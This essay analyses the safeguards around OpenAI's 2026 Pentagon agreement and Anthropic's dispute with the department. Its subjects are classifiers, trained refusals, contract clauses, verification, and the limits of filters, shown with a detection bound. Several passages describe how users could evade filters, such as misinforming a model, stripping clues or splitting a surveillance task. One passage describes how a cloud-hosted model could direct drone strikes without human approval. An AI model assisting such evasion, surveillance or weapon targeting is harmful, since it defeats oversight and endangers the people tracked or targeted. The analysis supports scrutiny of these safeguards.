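# Safety Layers and Safety Theater in AI Systems Sold to Governments

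## What a safety layer is and how the dispute began

Several American AI companies sell their language models to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Some of these companies have red lines, uses they say they will not allow, such as mass domestic surveillance. A company can write its red lines into a contract or usage policy, but written rules alone do not technically prevent those uses. It can also build a safety layer, which is everything around a model or trained into it that limits what the model does for a user. This includes refusals, filters, monitoring and rules on access.

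On February 27, 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, which carry secret information and have no connection to the public internet. OpenAI said that a safety layer under its own control, which it calls a "safety stack", would help keep the Pentagon from crossing the company's red lines. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had lost its government business the same day after refusing to give up two restrictions. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater" in a memo to employees. OpenAI has said that other labs rely on weaker safeguards than its own. Because the two companies compete for the same customer, their claims about each other need to be checked against other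 evidence.

### One request, from login to answer

Suppose an analyst at a military command has a table of phone locations that her agency bought from a data broker. She pastes it into a chat window and asks which phones spent the night at a certain address in Ohio. Up to six controls, run by different parties, may stand between her question and an answer that somebody acts on.

She has to log in, and her agency normally decides who holds an account and on which network. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) lists authentication and access controls among the security measures for an earlier military chatbot. A developer can ask in its contract that certain offices not use the system, as OpenAI did with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but it then depends on the customer to keep them out.

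The application next puts a block of text in front of her question. These system instructions set the model's role and list what it should avoid, and users normally never see them. Whoever builds the application writes them. For ChatGPT, that is OpenAI. For other platforms, it may be an integrator, a company or office that builds a larger product around someone else's model. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI, named several such platforms, including the Maven Smart System and the Army's workspace powered by Ask Sage. Users can sometimes add instructions too. The Department of War includes "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with user-written instructions, among the core features of its military ChatGPT. System instructions are the easiest part of the layer to repair or undo, because anyone with the right access can rewrite them in minutes.

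The model may then decline to answer, because developers train models to refuse some requests. These refusals come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An agency that uses a model through the cloud cannot edit the weights, but it can reword the request or press the developer for a more compliant version. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon just hours after Trump orders* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff the government would not force the company to make a model do a task the model had refused. Trained refusals are the part of the safety layer that the developer controls most firmly, though it can loosen them as well as tighten them. OpenAI alleges in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that other labs loosened theirs for national security customers, and promises not to deliver "guardrails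 off" models itself.

A separate model, called a classifier, may also check the text that goes into and comes out of the main model. It scores the text and flags or blocks what it scores as forbidden. Whoever operates the classifier chooses the score at which it blocks. A low threshold catches a larger share of the forbidden uses (the detection rate) but also blocks a larger share of the permitted ones by mistake (the false alarm rate). Moving the threshold changes the protection, but the product looks the same from outside. OpenAI says that it will run and update the classifiers in its classified deployment. The classifiers also need data centers to run in, and a news report carried by LexisNexis describes cloud providers already embedded in federal systems, such as Amazon's AWS, as a route to government contracts for OpenAI. OpenAI does not say in its post whether the data center operator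 can change the classifiers' settings.

Logging comes next, if the system keeps logs. Users of the Air Force chatbot had to accept that the government routinely monitors the system and may inspect stored data at any time, for purposes that include misconduct investigations. So the analyst's employer could read her question months later, though the developer may not be able to. For a separate, unclassified deployment, OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data will stay isolated in the government's environment. Isolation protects the data well, but it probably also makes a pattern of misuse harder for OpenAI to notice, because the customer holds the evidence.

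A person may do the final check. "Human in the loop" usually means that an officer must approve an action before anyone takes it, and the agency decides whether to require this. OpenAI uses similar words for its own engineers and researchers with security clearances, who will help the government and improve the system, but it does not say that they approve individual requests.

The red lines are supposed to restrain the Pentagon, which also has a large say over the accounts, the logs and the final approval. A developer that wants to enforce a limit against the customer's wishes therefore has to rely on refusals and classifiers, or learn of a breach some other way and end the contract.

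### Three meanings of safety

People who sell AI to governments and people who buy it use "safety" for three separate properties. Security accreditation covers whether outsiders can break in and whether sensitive information can leak out. Limits on use cover what the customer may do with a model, even one that works perfectly well. Reliability means whether the answers are right. An accredited system could keep the analyst's table hidden from foreign spies and still identify the wrong phone, or identify the right one during surveillance that the developer forbids.

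GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, is a good example of how they run together. It opened on December 9, 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026 that ChatGPT would join. In June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, an OpenAI employee said the company expected to launch in early July, pending certification. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, went live on August 31, the same day as Elon Musk's Grok.

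Months of security testing came in between. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests described them for Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). To build the environment, the Defense Information Systems Agency finds computing power, tracks users and their security conditions, compiles the data the model will use and anticipates the requests people may make. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get into the environment or the model might get out.

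Nearly all of that is security accreditation. The Pentagon then cleared ChatGPT Mil at Impact Level 5 for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes this as the highest authorization for cloud systems that hold such data. The Department of War published no accuracy figures in its launch announcement and no list of forbidden uses. Somebody may have measured the error rate and kept it private, and the former official was describing the process in general. But the clearance doesn't show that ChatGPT Mil answers correctly or that it would refuse the analyst's request.

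The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from February, cites 100% uptime as evidence of the platform's "proven reliability". That means the service never went down, but the wording makes it easy to miss that a service can stay up all year while giving wrong answers. Vincent calls the output of such models "convincing but not always correct". In December, about a week after the platform's launch, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had not yet issued comprehensive guides or formal training beyond a ban on uploading personal data. By February, the department was speaking of training for all personnel.

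OpenAI used all three meanings in a few lines of its February announcement. Under a heading about secure construction, it promised safeguards that promote "robustness and reliability" while "supporting all lawful uses". The last phrase is close to "all lawful purposes", the contract standard the Pentagon sought from its suppliers, which lets it use a model for anything the law permits. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov on background that they do not want models on GenAI.mil used for combat, but a preference stated anonymously to a reporter is a weak limit.

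Anthropic's position also mixes meanings. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published the day before the break, Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance as a use that is incompatible with democratic values, however well the model performs. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is largely about reliability. He writes that current systems are "simply not reliable enough" and that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense. Better models would weaken the objection to weapons but not the objection to surveillance. They might even strengthen the objection to surveillance, since a more capable model is better at assembling scattered records into a picture of someone's life.

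### Where "theater" comes from

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, coined "security theater" in 2003 for new measures that conveyed safety but accomplished little, according to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), a profile of him. In the profile, he criticizes measures such as making air travelers pour out their water and take off their shoes. Mother Jones quotes his definition of security theater as measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". He gives the example of a guard in an office lobby who looks at photo IDs. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, Glaskowsky (2008) gives a milder definition, in which the measures do not "significantly" improve security.

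The milder version is more useful, because under the strict definition almost any safeguard avoids being theater by stopping one careless person. Schneier also says that security is both a feeling and a reality, and that the two can differ. This suggests treating theater as a matter of degree, based on how far the reassurance a measure gives exceeds the reduction in risk. If *b* is the reduction in the chance of some harm that an audience believes in, and *r* is the actual reduction, the amount of theater is *b* − *r* whenever *b* is larger. Suppose employees believe that a filter cuts the chance of a certain misuse by 90 percentage points, but it actually cuts it by 30. The filter is worth having, but the amount of theater is 60 points, or two thirds of the reduction employees believe in.

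On this definition, anyone who calls a safety layer theater has to specify a harm and an audience. The harm matters because the same classifier might work well against requests for help with biological weapons and badly against surveillance. One audience for OpenAI's safety stack was its own workforce. Many employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines, Nolan reports, and Altman described the stack at a staff meeting a few hours before he announced the deal. He had a motive to reassure them, but that isn't evidence about whether the stack works. A company can reduce theater by claiming less, without changing the technology. Theater also doesn't require lying, since engineers can believe in a filter they have never tested against the harm in question.

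Some theater may be useful. Linux Pro Magazine's *USENIX LISA* reports a keynote in which Schneier argued that it plays a role, with the safety screw cap as an example. When people fear a danger more than they should, a comforting measure can bring their fear closer to the actual risk. That defense seems hard to apply to a safety layer at the Pentagon, because the public cannot observe what happens on a classified network and so cannot know whether it is worrying too much or too little.

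### From the first contracts to the apology

- July 14, 2025: The Pentagon announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's award, for prototypes, had become public in June, when the government had committed just under $2 million of the money, according to Breaking Defense (2025).
- February 26, 2026: Amodei publishes his refusal to accept "any lawful use" without the two exceptions. He says that the Pentagon has threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems.
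- February 27: President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says he will designate the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Within hours Altman announces OpenAI's deal. Amodei writes his memo the same day.
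- February 28: OpenAI publishes some of the contract's wording and its own list of safeguards.
- March 2: OpenAI announces added wording on domestic surveillance. It later concedes that the original deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", Nolan reports.
- March 4: The news site The Information obtains the memo, according to Semafor. Anthropic receives the formal letter of designation, which it goes on to challenge in court; a federal judge rules against the Pentagon in late August.
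- March 5: Amodei apologizes.

The memo's timing affects its value as evidence. Amodei wrote it before OpenAI had published any contract language and three days before the added wording, so he cannot have been judging the agreement in its final form. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologizes for the memo's tone, says it does not reflect his "careful or considered views", and calls it out of date. He does not say which of its claims about OpenAI's safeguards he would now withdraw.

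## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, claim by claim

OpenAI published its case for the deal on February 28, 2026, the day after it signed. The company named three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for "high-stakes automated decisions", such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. In its answers to likely questions about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, OpenAI wrote both times that it was "confident that this cannot happen".

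The confidence rests on five protections.

| Protection | What it would prevent if it worked | What it depends on | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stack under OpenAI's "full discretion" | The model answering forbidden requests | Refusals and classifiers that recognize those requests, and OpenAI keeping them strict when the customer complains | A short description, with no test results |
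| Cloud-only deployment | Anyone running the model on a drone or missile | The model's weights staying in the data center | OpenAI's statement |
| Cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" | Misuse that software misses | What the staff may see, and whom they may tell | Their general role |
| Contract terms | Uses that the terms forbid | The exact wording, and OpenAI finding out about a breach | Two paragraphs from February and two sentences from March |
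| Existing law | Illegal surveillance and illegal uses of force | What the law covers, and whether it changes | The statutes, but not how the Pentagon applies them on classified networks |

The published clauses don't mention a safety stack, cloud hosting or cleared staff. The only public evidence for those protections is OpenAI's description of a document it has not released. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, first promised a fuller explanation of the terms and then told a questioner on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

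### What the published clauses forbid

The contract begins by permitting the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the Pentagon had also asked for "all lawful uses" in its earlier deal with OpenAI, which covered the Pentagon's unclassified platform. Any red line in the contract therefore has to narrow this very broad permission.

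The agreement does little to restrict the use of OpenAI's system in weapons. The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause doesn't apply where no such rule requires it. Howard and Versweyveld, co-founders of the company Virgil Law, describe this in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) as a constraint followed by a carve-out that restores the original permission. They quote Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, who points out that the department can "change its own policies whenever it wants". OpenAI's red line has no such exception, so the contract prohibits less than the red line it is supposed to protect.

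The clause still means that if an officer broke the department's current rules on human control, that would also be a breach of contract. OpenAI would then have grounds for leaving the agreement that it would otherwise lack.

The third red line has the same problem, though it has drawn less attention. The contract clause covers only high-stakes decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker". The red line seems to forbid using the model to score the department's civilian employees for loyalty, but the clause wouldn't prohibit this if no rule required a person to approve each score.

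The February wording on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". This arguably allowed monitoring with a time limit or a supervisor's signature. EFF, the digital-rights group, asks what "unconstrained" means "and according to whom". The phrase "private information" probably left a bigger gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the phrase left out location records, browsing histories and financial details bought from data brokers.

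Existing law does not fill that gap. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) cites an interview with Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who says that government authorities may lawfully buy such data and that nothing now prohibits them from having AI analyze it in bulk. The Intercept cites a 2021 investigation which found that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had bought Americans' location data without a warrant and with its lawyers' approval. Yet when asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercial data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". OpenAI's February argument that a limit to lawful uses already excludes mass surveillance holds only if she was right.

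OpenAI and the Pentagon addressed the gap on March 2 with new wording that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence states that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

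The new sentence is a real gain. In February, the analyst with her table of purchased phone locations could have argued that bought data was not private information. After March 2, she would be deliberately tracking people in the United States with commercial data, which the new sentence describes. Bullock, who had strongly criticized the first version, called the new one "a significant improvement" on surveillance but said it does not address autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*.

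Critics object mainly to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". According to EFF, the government has maintained for years that it sweeps up Americans' communications only incidentally, while targeting foreigners. Suppose the analyst instead loads the phone records of a whole city and asks which phones came near a visiting foreign officer. The answer includes hundreds of Americans, though she was not looking for them. The Pentagon could say that it had not surveilled them intentionally, and nothing in the published text clearly contradicts that. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card". The contract language also does not define "surveillance", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would even count compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases.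 Carson is not a neutral source, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

Amodei's memo suggests why the wording mattered. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, the memo says that late in the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". Amodei was a party to those talks, so this is only one side's account. But "analysis" is broader than "deliberate tracking" and would have covered the analyst's second request as well as her first.

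It is also unclear whether the March wording became binding. Axios reported at the time that the two sides had agreed on it but had not formally signed. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said the signed agreement reflects the red lines, but did not mention the March wording.

The Pentagon also gave an assurance in March that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Mulligan named the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. OpenAI published no clause to this effect and said only that the department had "affirmed" it. Carson said he did not believe the provision was in the contract. The assurance matters because Mulligan also said, as Gizmodo reported, that OpenAI "would have required different contract provisions" for the NSA. By her account, then, the published clauses would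 not be enough for an agency whose main business is surveillance. The exclusion also leaves other parts of the military free to analyze purchased data for their own operations.

### Whether the contract fixes today's law in place

OpenAI says the Pentagon could not escape the contract's limits by rewriting its policies. According to OpenAI, the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if the rules change. If that were right, it would fix much of what is wrong with the weapons clause. Even if Defense Secretary Hegseth dropped a requirement for human control, that requirement would still apply to OpenAI's models.

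When a user on X asked which law "applicable law" meant, Mulligan replied that OpenAI intended the law at the time of signing. The published wording doesn't support this well. Howard and Versweyveld argue that American courts would read the phrase as the law at the time somebody acts. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which concerned savings banks whose agreements with regulators required them to comply with "all applicable statutes". Howard and Versweyveld read the Supreme Court's decision as holding that the banks had to obey later laws too. Parties who want the old law to govern normally include a "freezing clause", and OpenAI has not published one.

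Part of their argument goes too far. They also rely on a 1911 case about a couple who lost the free passes a railroad had given them for life, because Congress later banned free passes. In that case, a new law forbade what the contract promised, whereas the fear about OpenAI's contract is that a new policy will permit more than the old one did. A buyer can promise to be stricter than the law requires, so the Pentagon could have promised to follow its 2023 rules for the life of the contract. Old cases about the power of Congress don't settle whether the Pentagon made that promise.

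OpenAI's best evidence is a date. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as "dtd 25 January 2023", and a lawyer for OpenAI could reasonably ask why anyone would write the date if any later version would do. The trouble is where the date stands. It belongs to a sentence about "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous systems. The clause about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date at all. So even if a court agreed that the date froze something, it would freeze a testing requirement and leave the rule on human control free to change. (The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the other statutes are just parts of their names.)

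A person close to the deal told Axios, in *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), that the restrictions reflect existing law and Pentagon policy and that nobody had meant to invent new legal standards. That person seems to have understood the deal as its critics do. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, said OpenAI and the Pentagon may understand their contract differently. Mulligan's explanation of what OpenAI "intended" makes that more plausible. An officer deciding what the contract allows will presumably ask the Pentagon's lawyers rather than OpenAI's.

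The March sentence on surveillance is stronger than the rest because it contains its own prohibition, which could still apply if the law changed. But it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the government could argue that it prohibits only what those laws prohibit.

### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

OpenAI also argues that its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) explains that edge deployment means running a model on a device in the field, which could include aircraft and drones. If the weights never leave the data center, nobody can load the model onto a drone and send it out of radio contact to attack targets on its own. This is a solid limit, and OpenAI can enforce it without judging anyone's intentions.

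But a model can choose a target without being on the weapon. A drone could send pictures over a satellite link to a program in the data center, which passes them to the model and prompts it to choose a vehicle to hit. The program then sends the answer to the drone, and the drone's autopilot does the rest. The model stays in the cloud throughout, and no person approves the strike. OpenAI could say that the model is not "powering" the weapon, but the model would be directing it, and both the red line and the contract clause use the verb "direct."

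OpenAI could give a better reply than the one it published. A weapon that depends on a distant server is a poor substitute for one that runs its software on board, because communication links fail, an enemy can jam them, and large models take time to answer. A military that wanted full autonomy would probably use other software. Cloud hosting also sends every request through machines where OpenAI runs its classifiers. An automated stream of drone pictures, each with a request for coordinates, would look quite different from a staff officer's questions, and OpenAI might notice it and cut it off.

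This reply applies much better to fast combat than to slow combat. A bridge or a parked missile launcher may stay in place for hours, so a few seconds' delay hardly matters and the operator can try again when the link drops. The point about detection also replaces the original claim with a weaker one. OpenAI had described cloud hosting as a barrier that makes forbidden uses impossible, whereas this point is only that hosting might let OpenAI catch them. Detection would then depend on the classifiers, which can check a request and an answer but not what a program does with the answer afterwards.

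The distinction between cloud and edge hardly matters for cyberattacks, because an attack on a computer network can start in a data center. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) mentions recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The published clauses leave open whether software that attacks without human approval counts as an autonomous weapon.

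### What independent verification would need

The boldest claim in OpenAI's post is that its deployment "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". "Independently" has to mean independently of the Pentagon, since OpenAI would be checking on its own customer. OpenAI can look at its own servers for the public version of ChatGPT, but on a classified network it needs the customer's cooperation at nearly every step.

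To verify its red lines, OpenAI would need logs of what users asked and what the model answered, and someone there would have to be able to read them over a long enough period to spot a pattern. Even complete logs might contain a list of targets without showing whether an officer reviewed it, or a table of phone records without showing where the records came from. Amodei made this point about models in his memo, and it also applies to people reading logs. For the red line on weapons, OpenAI would also have to learn what happened after the model answered.

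It would also need the authority to change the classifiers. OpenAI says it will run and update them, and Goldman reports that Altman told staff the company would control how safeguards work and which models are deployed where. Axios reported that he had asked in an earlier memo for the ability to keep strengthening monitoring as OpenAI learns from real use. But on a network with no internet connection, someone has to carry each update in, and the people who run the network have to approve it. OpenAI has published no term on how quickly they must do so or what happens if they refuse.

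Axios described the cleared researchers Altman wanted as people who would track how the military uses the technology and advise the government on risks, which means they would report to the party they are watching. An engineer who saw the model sorting through Americans' phone records would hold a clearance that the government grants and can take away, and she could not lawfully describe secret work to the public. The public terms don't settle whether she could tell managers at OpenAI who were not cleared for that program. The former Pentagon official who spoke to The Intercept in March wondered whether even a one-star general could raise such a problem without Hegseth "moving them around", though OpenAI's engineer would at least not work for the Pentagon.

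The signed contract may deal with some of this, but the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the February 27 version it released to The Intercept.

Some of the terms did not exist yet. On March 4, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder, which reported her remark, added that a three-month implementation period would settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms and the specific situations in which the military would use the models. Four days earlier, OpenAI had said it was confident, partly because of that same safety stack. Companies often sign first and build afterwards, and OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. But its February post presented as a guarantee what was only a forecast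 about a system whose terms it was still working out.

Three months from early March ended in early June, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced how the negotiations came out or whether the implementation period finished on time. The August launch of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil doesn't settle either point, because that is a separate, unclassified deployment. OpenAI's publications since then are more general. In July it issued national security principles that repeat the three red lines, and it now backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of its most advanced models across "most internal and external deployment settings", which may or may not include the Pentagon's classified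 networks. The safeguard terms may be finished and secret, or they may have changed since March.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote after the March changes that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, as TechRadar reported. Other employees, along with outside analysts, wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. Such a review would be cheap and would resolve much of the argument over wording, but it would not show whether the classifiers work.

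### Operational decisions and the right to leave

On March 3, Altman told employees that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" about the military's use of its technology, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*. He said staff might approve of one military action and object to another, but told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that." The Intercept, citing CNBC, reports that he said Hegseth holds the final authority.

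This is compatible with a safety stack if OpenAI decides what the model will answer and the Pentagon decides what to do with the answers. That division suits the red line on surveillance fairly well, because the answer itself, a list of Americans and where they slept, is the forbidden product. It suits the red line on weapons badly, because whether a person approves a strike before it happens is clearly an operational decision, and by Altman's account those decisions belong to the government.

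The division also leaves unclear which term prevails if a classifier stops a lawful request. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI has full discretion over a safety stack that could block some of them, and the published text doesn't resolve the conflict. Altman had assured staff that the government would respect refusals. If the signed contract contains that promise, it is worth more than any clause OpenAI has published, because OpenAI could block a legal use the same day without proving that anyone had broken the contract. The Pentagon evidently cares about refusals. In a contract document it released, it asked for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the document was a draft and that the final contract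 omits the phrase.

If blocking fails, OpenAI can end the contract. "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the ..." OpenAI writes in its post, adding that it doesn't expect this to happen. Termination cannot undo a surveillance program or a strike. OpenAI would first have to learn of the violation, on a network where the customer controls most of the evidence. The use would also have to violate the contract, and a strike without human approval might not if the department had already changed its policy.

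Leaving could also be expensive. Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk after it declined new terms, and a supplier that left during a war might be treated worse. The August ruling in Anthropic's favor may make the next company less afraid of such a designation, but the ruling took about six months.

The threat of leaving is also weaker than it was in February. Goldman writes that Anthropic was then the only large commercial AI company whose models were approved for use at the Pentagon. The department has since reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified networks. OpenAI itself asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, but each additional supplier makes it easier for the Pentagon to let OpenAI go.

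## Palantir's proposed filter and what a filter cannot see

Like OpenAI, Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies key software to the Pentagon, had a technical answer to the dispute over red lines. According to Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, Palantir was the main channel through which the department used Claude. Amodei wrote in his February 27 memo that Palantir had offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier, or some similar machine-learning system, that would supposedly block certain uses of their models. Palantir does not seem to have published a description of it, so outsiders don't know what inputs the classifier would have used or who would have set its threshold.

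### Amodei's verdict and Palantir's reply

According to The Decoder, Amodei told his more than 2,000 employees that Palantir had mistaken Anthropic's objection for a morale problem, and was selling a way to soothe unhappy staff or hide from them what was going on. He also accused OpenAI of caring more about "placating employees" than about preventing misuse, according to TechRadar.

The memo's best-known sentence is about safety layers in general. The Decoder quotes Amodei as writing that "these kinds of approaches" do have some effect but are, in military applications, "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". If theater is the gap between the protection an audience believes in and the protection it gets, he was saying that such layers deliver about a fifth of the protection people believe they have. He introduced the estimate as "our general sense", and the memo as reported contains no test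 results or count of requests to support it. The Decoder drops the "maybe" in its opening line and applies the 80% to OpenAI's contract, which makes a rough guess about a type of safeguard look like a finding about one agreement.

The account of Palantir's motives also calls for caution because it comes from one side, and Amodei wrote it within hours of losing his government business to a competitor. He later apologized for the memo. Fortune (2026) reported that it drew a backlash even from people who had broadly sympathized with Anthropic. The sympathetic blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, considered most of the memo correct technical explanation but called some statements ill-considered. The complaint about Palantir also doesn't apply to OpenAI's safety stack. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said the company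 is not working with Palantir on defense business, and OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers.

Palantir does not appear to have publicly answered the memo's account. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke about the wider dispute at least twice that month, but he does not mention a classifier in either report. At a technology summit he called Palantir "the anti-surveillance company" and said he had been heavily involved in the question of "what can be deployed, where it can be deployed", according to Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*. On March 12 he told Mathews that "there was never a sense that these products would be used domestically", and declined to give details of the talks.

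If Karp believed that, then a filter against domestic surveillance had little purpose except to calm people down. That is close to Amodei's version, but without the bad faith. Palantir may also have thought that an imperfect filter was better than a broken partnership. Gioino notes that Palantir's platform depends on plugging in the best models available, and losing Claude would have forced the company to rebuild parts of it mid-contract.

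### The same request in two settings

The memo's technical argument does not depend on any of this. Amodei wrote that a model lacks the information to determine whether there is a human in the loop, whether its data come from Americans or foreigners, and whether people gave the data with consent or somebody bought them "in sketchier ways". Each of these facts can determine whether a use is permitted, and the text of a request may contain none of them.

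A security officer at an Army base in Ohio might have two tables of phone locations. One lists the phones near the main gate on one afternoon, and the other covers the whole county for a month. He might ask the model to match the phones in the two tables and list the address where each one is located at night.

In the first setting, the phones belong to the Army. The soldiers who carry them agreed in writing to let the base track them, and the officer wants to know whether a foreign spy with the same records could find out where they live. In the second setting, a data broker sold him both tables, there was a protest at the gate that afternoon, and he wants to know who attended. OpenAI's March wording on commercial data would forbid the second search. But the officer types the same words both times, the tables have the same columns, and both searches return a list of phones and addresses.

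Real requests usually carry more clues than this. Coordinates in Ohio show that the phones are in the United States, and forty phones that all spend the night in a barracks probably belong to soldiers. Amodei's three examples differ in how much a request can reveal, which his memo doesn't acknowledge, at least in the published quotations. Location data often reveal a country, but not anyone's citizenship. A table of coordinates doesn't show whether anyone consented. Any human review would come after the model answers, so the model couldn't detect it however well it read the request.

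An officer who wants to get past the filter can also remove the clues. He can convert the coordinates into distances from an unnamed point, or add a line saying the phones are Army property. Amodei wrote that getting around a model's refusals is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". Or he can split the job into a matching step, an address step and a step that adds names, none of which looks alarming alone. A filter that checks one request at a time would receive only pieces of what Anthropic, in its February 26 statement, called "scattered, individually innocuous data".

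Other misuse is evident in the text itself, where a classifier can look for it. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent, for example, is dangerous almost regardless of who sends it. Developers have published tests of classifiers on such material, but good results wouldn't show much about how a classifier would handle the two searches in Ohio.

### The most that any filter can catch

Statistics offers an exact version of this argument. A filter receives some material (the request, the attached data, the model's answer and whatever else its operator feeds it) and either flags it or lets it through. Let *P* be the distribution of that material in permitted use, meaning how often each possible input turns up, and let *Q* be its distribution in forbidden use. If *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false alarm rate, then

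*D* − *F* ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

where TV(*P*, *Q*) is the total variation distance between the two distributions. To find this distance, pick any group of inputs, such as all the requests that mention a street address. Work out what share of forbidden uses falls in the group and what share of permitted uses does, and take the difference. The total variation distance is the biggest difference that any choice of group can produce. It is 0 when permitted and forbidden uses look exactly alike and 1 when they never look alike.

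The bound holds because the inputs a filter flags are themselves a group. *D* is the share of forbidden uses that fall in that group and *F* is the share of permitted uses that do, so *D* − *F* can't exceed the largest such difference for any group. Randomizing the filter doesn't help, since that only averages the difference over several groups.

The total variation distance (TV) may be easier to understand as a guessing game. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between a permitted use and a forbidden one, then shows a player everything the filter would receive. The best possible player guesses correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. She is right 50% of the time at a distance of 0 and 52.5% of the time at 0.05.

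Suppose the distance is 0.05 and the customer will tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The filter then catches at most 5.1% of forbidden uses. A larger classifier or more training data can't raise this limit, because it applies to every filter that receives the same material. It also applies to a model's trained refusals and to a person who reads only the same text.

A filter may catch even less than 5.1% of forbidden uses. It gets close to that figure when the clues are concentrated, for instance if one forbidden request in 20 contains a data broker's name and no permitted request does. Suppose instead that the only clue is the word "residence", which appears in 55% of forbidden requests and 50% of permitted ones. The distance is still 0.05, but to stay within its allowance of false alarms, the filter can flag only one in 500 requests containing that word, so it catches 0.11% of forbidden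 uses.

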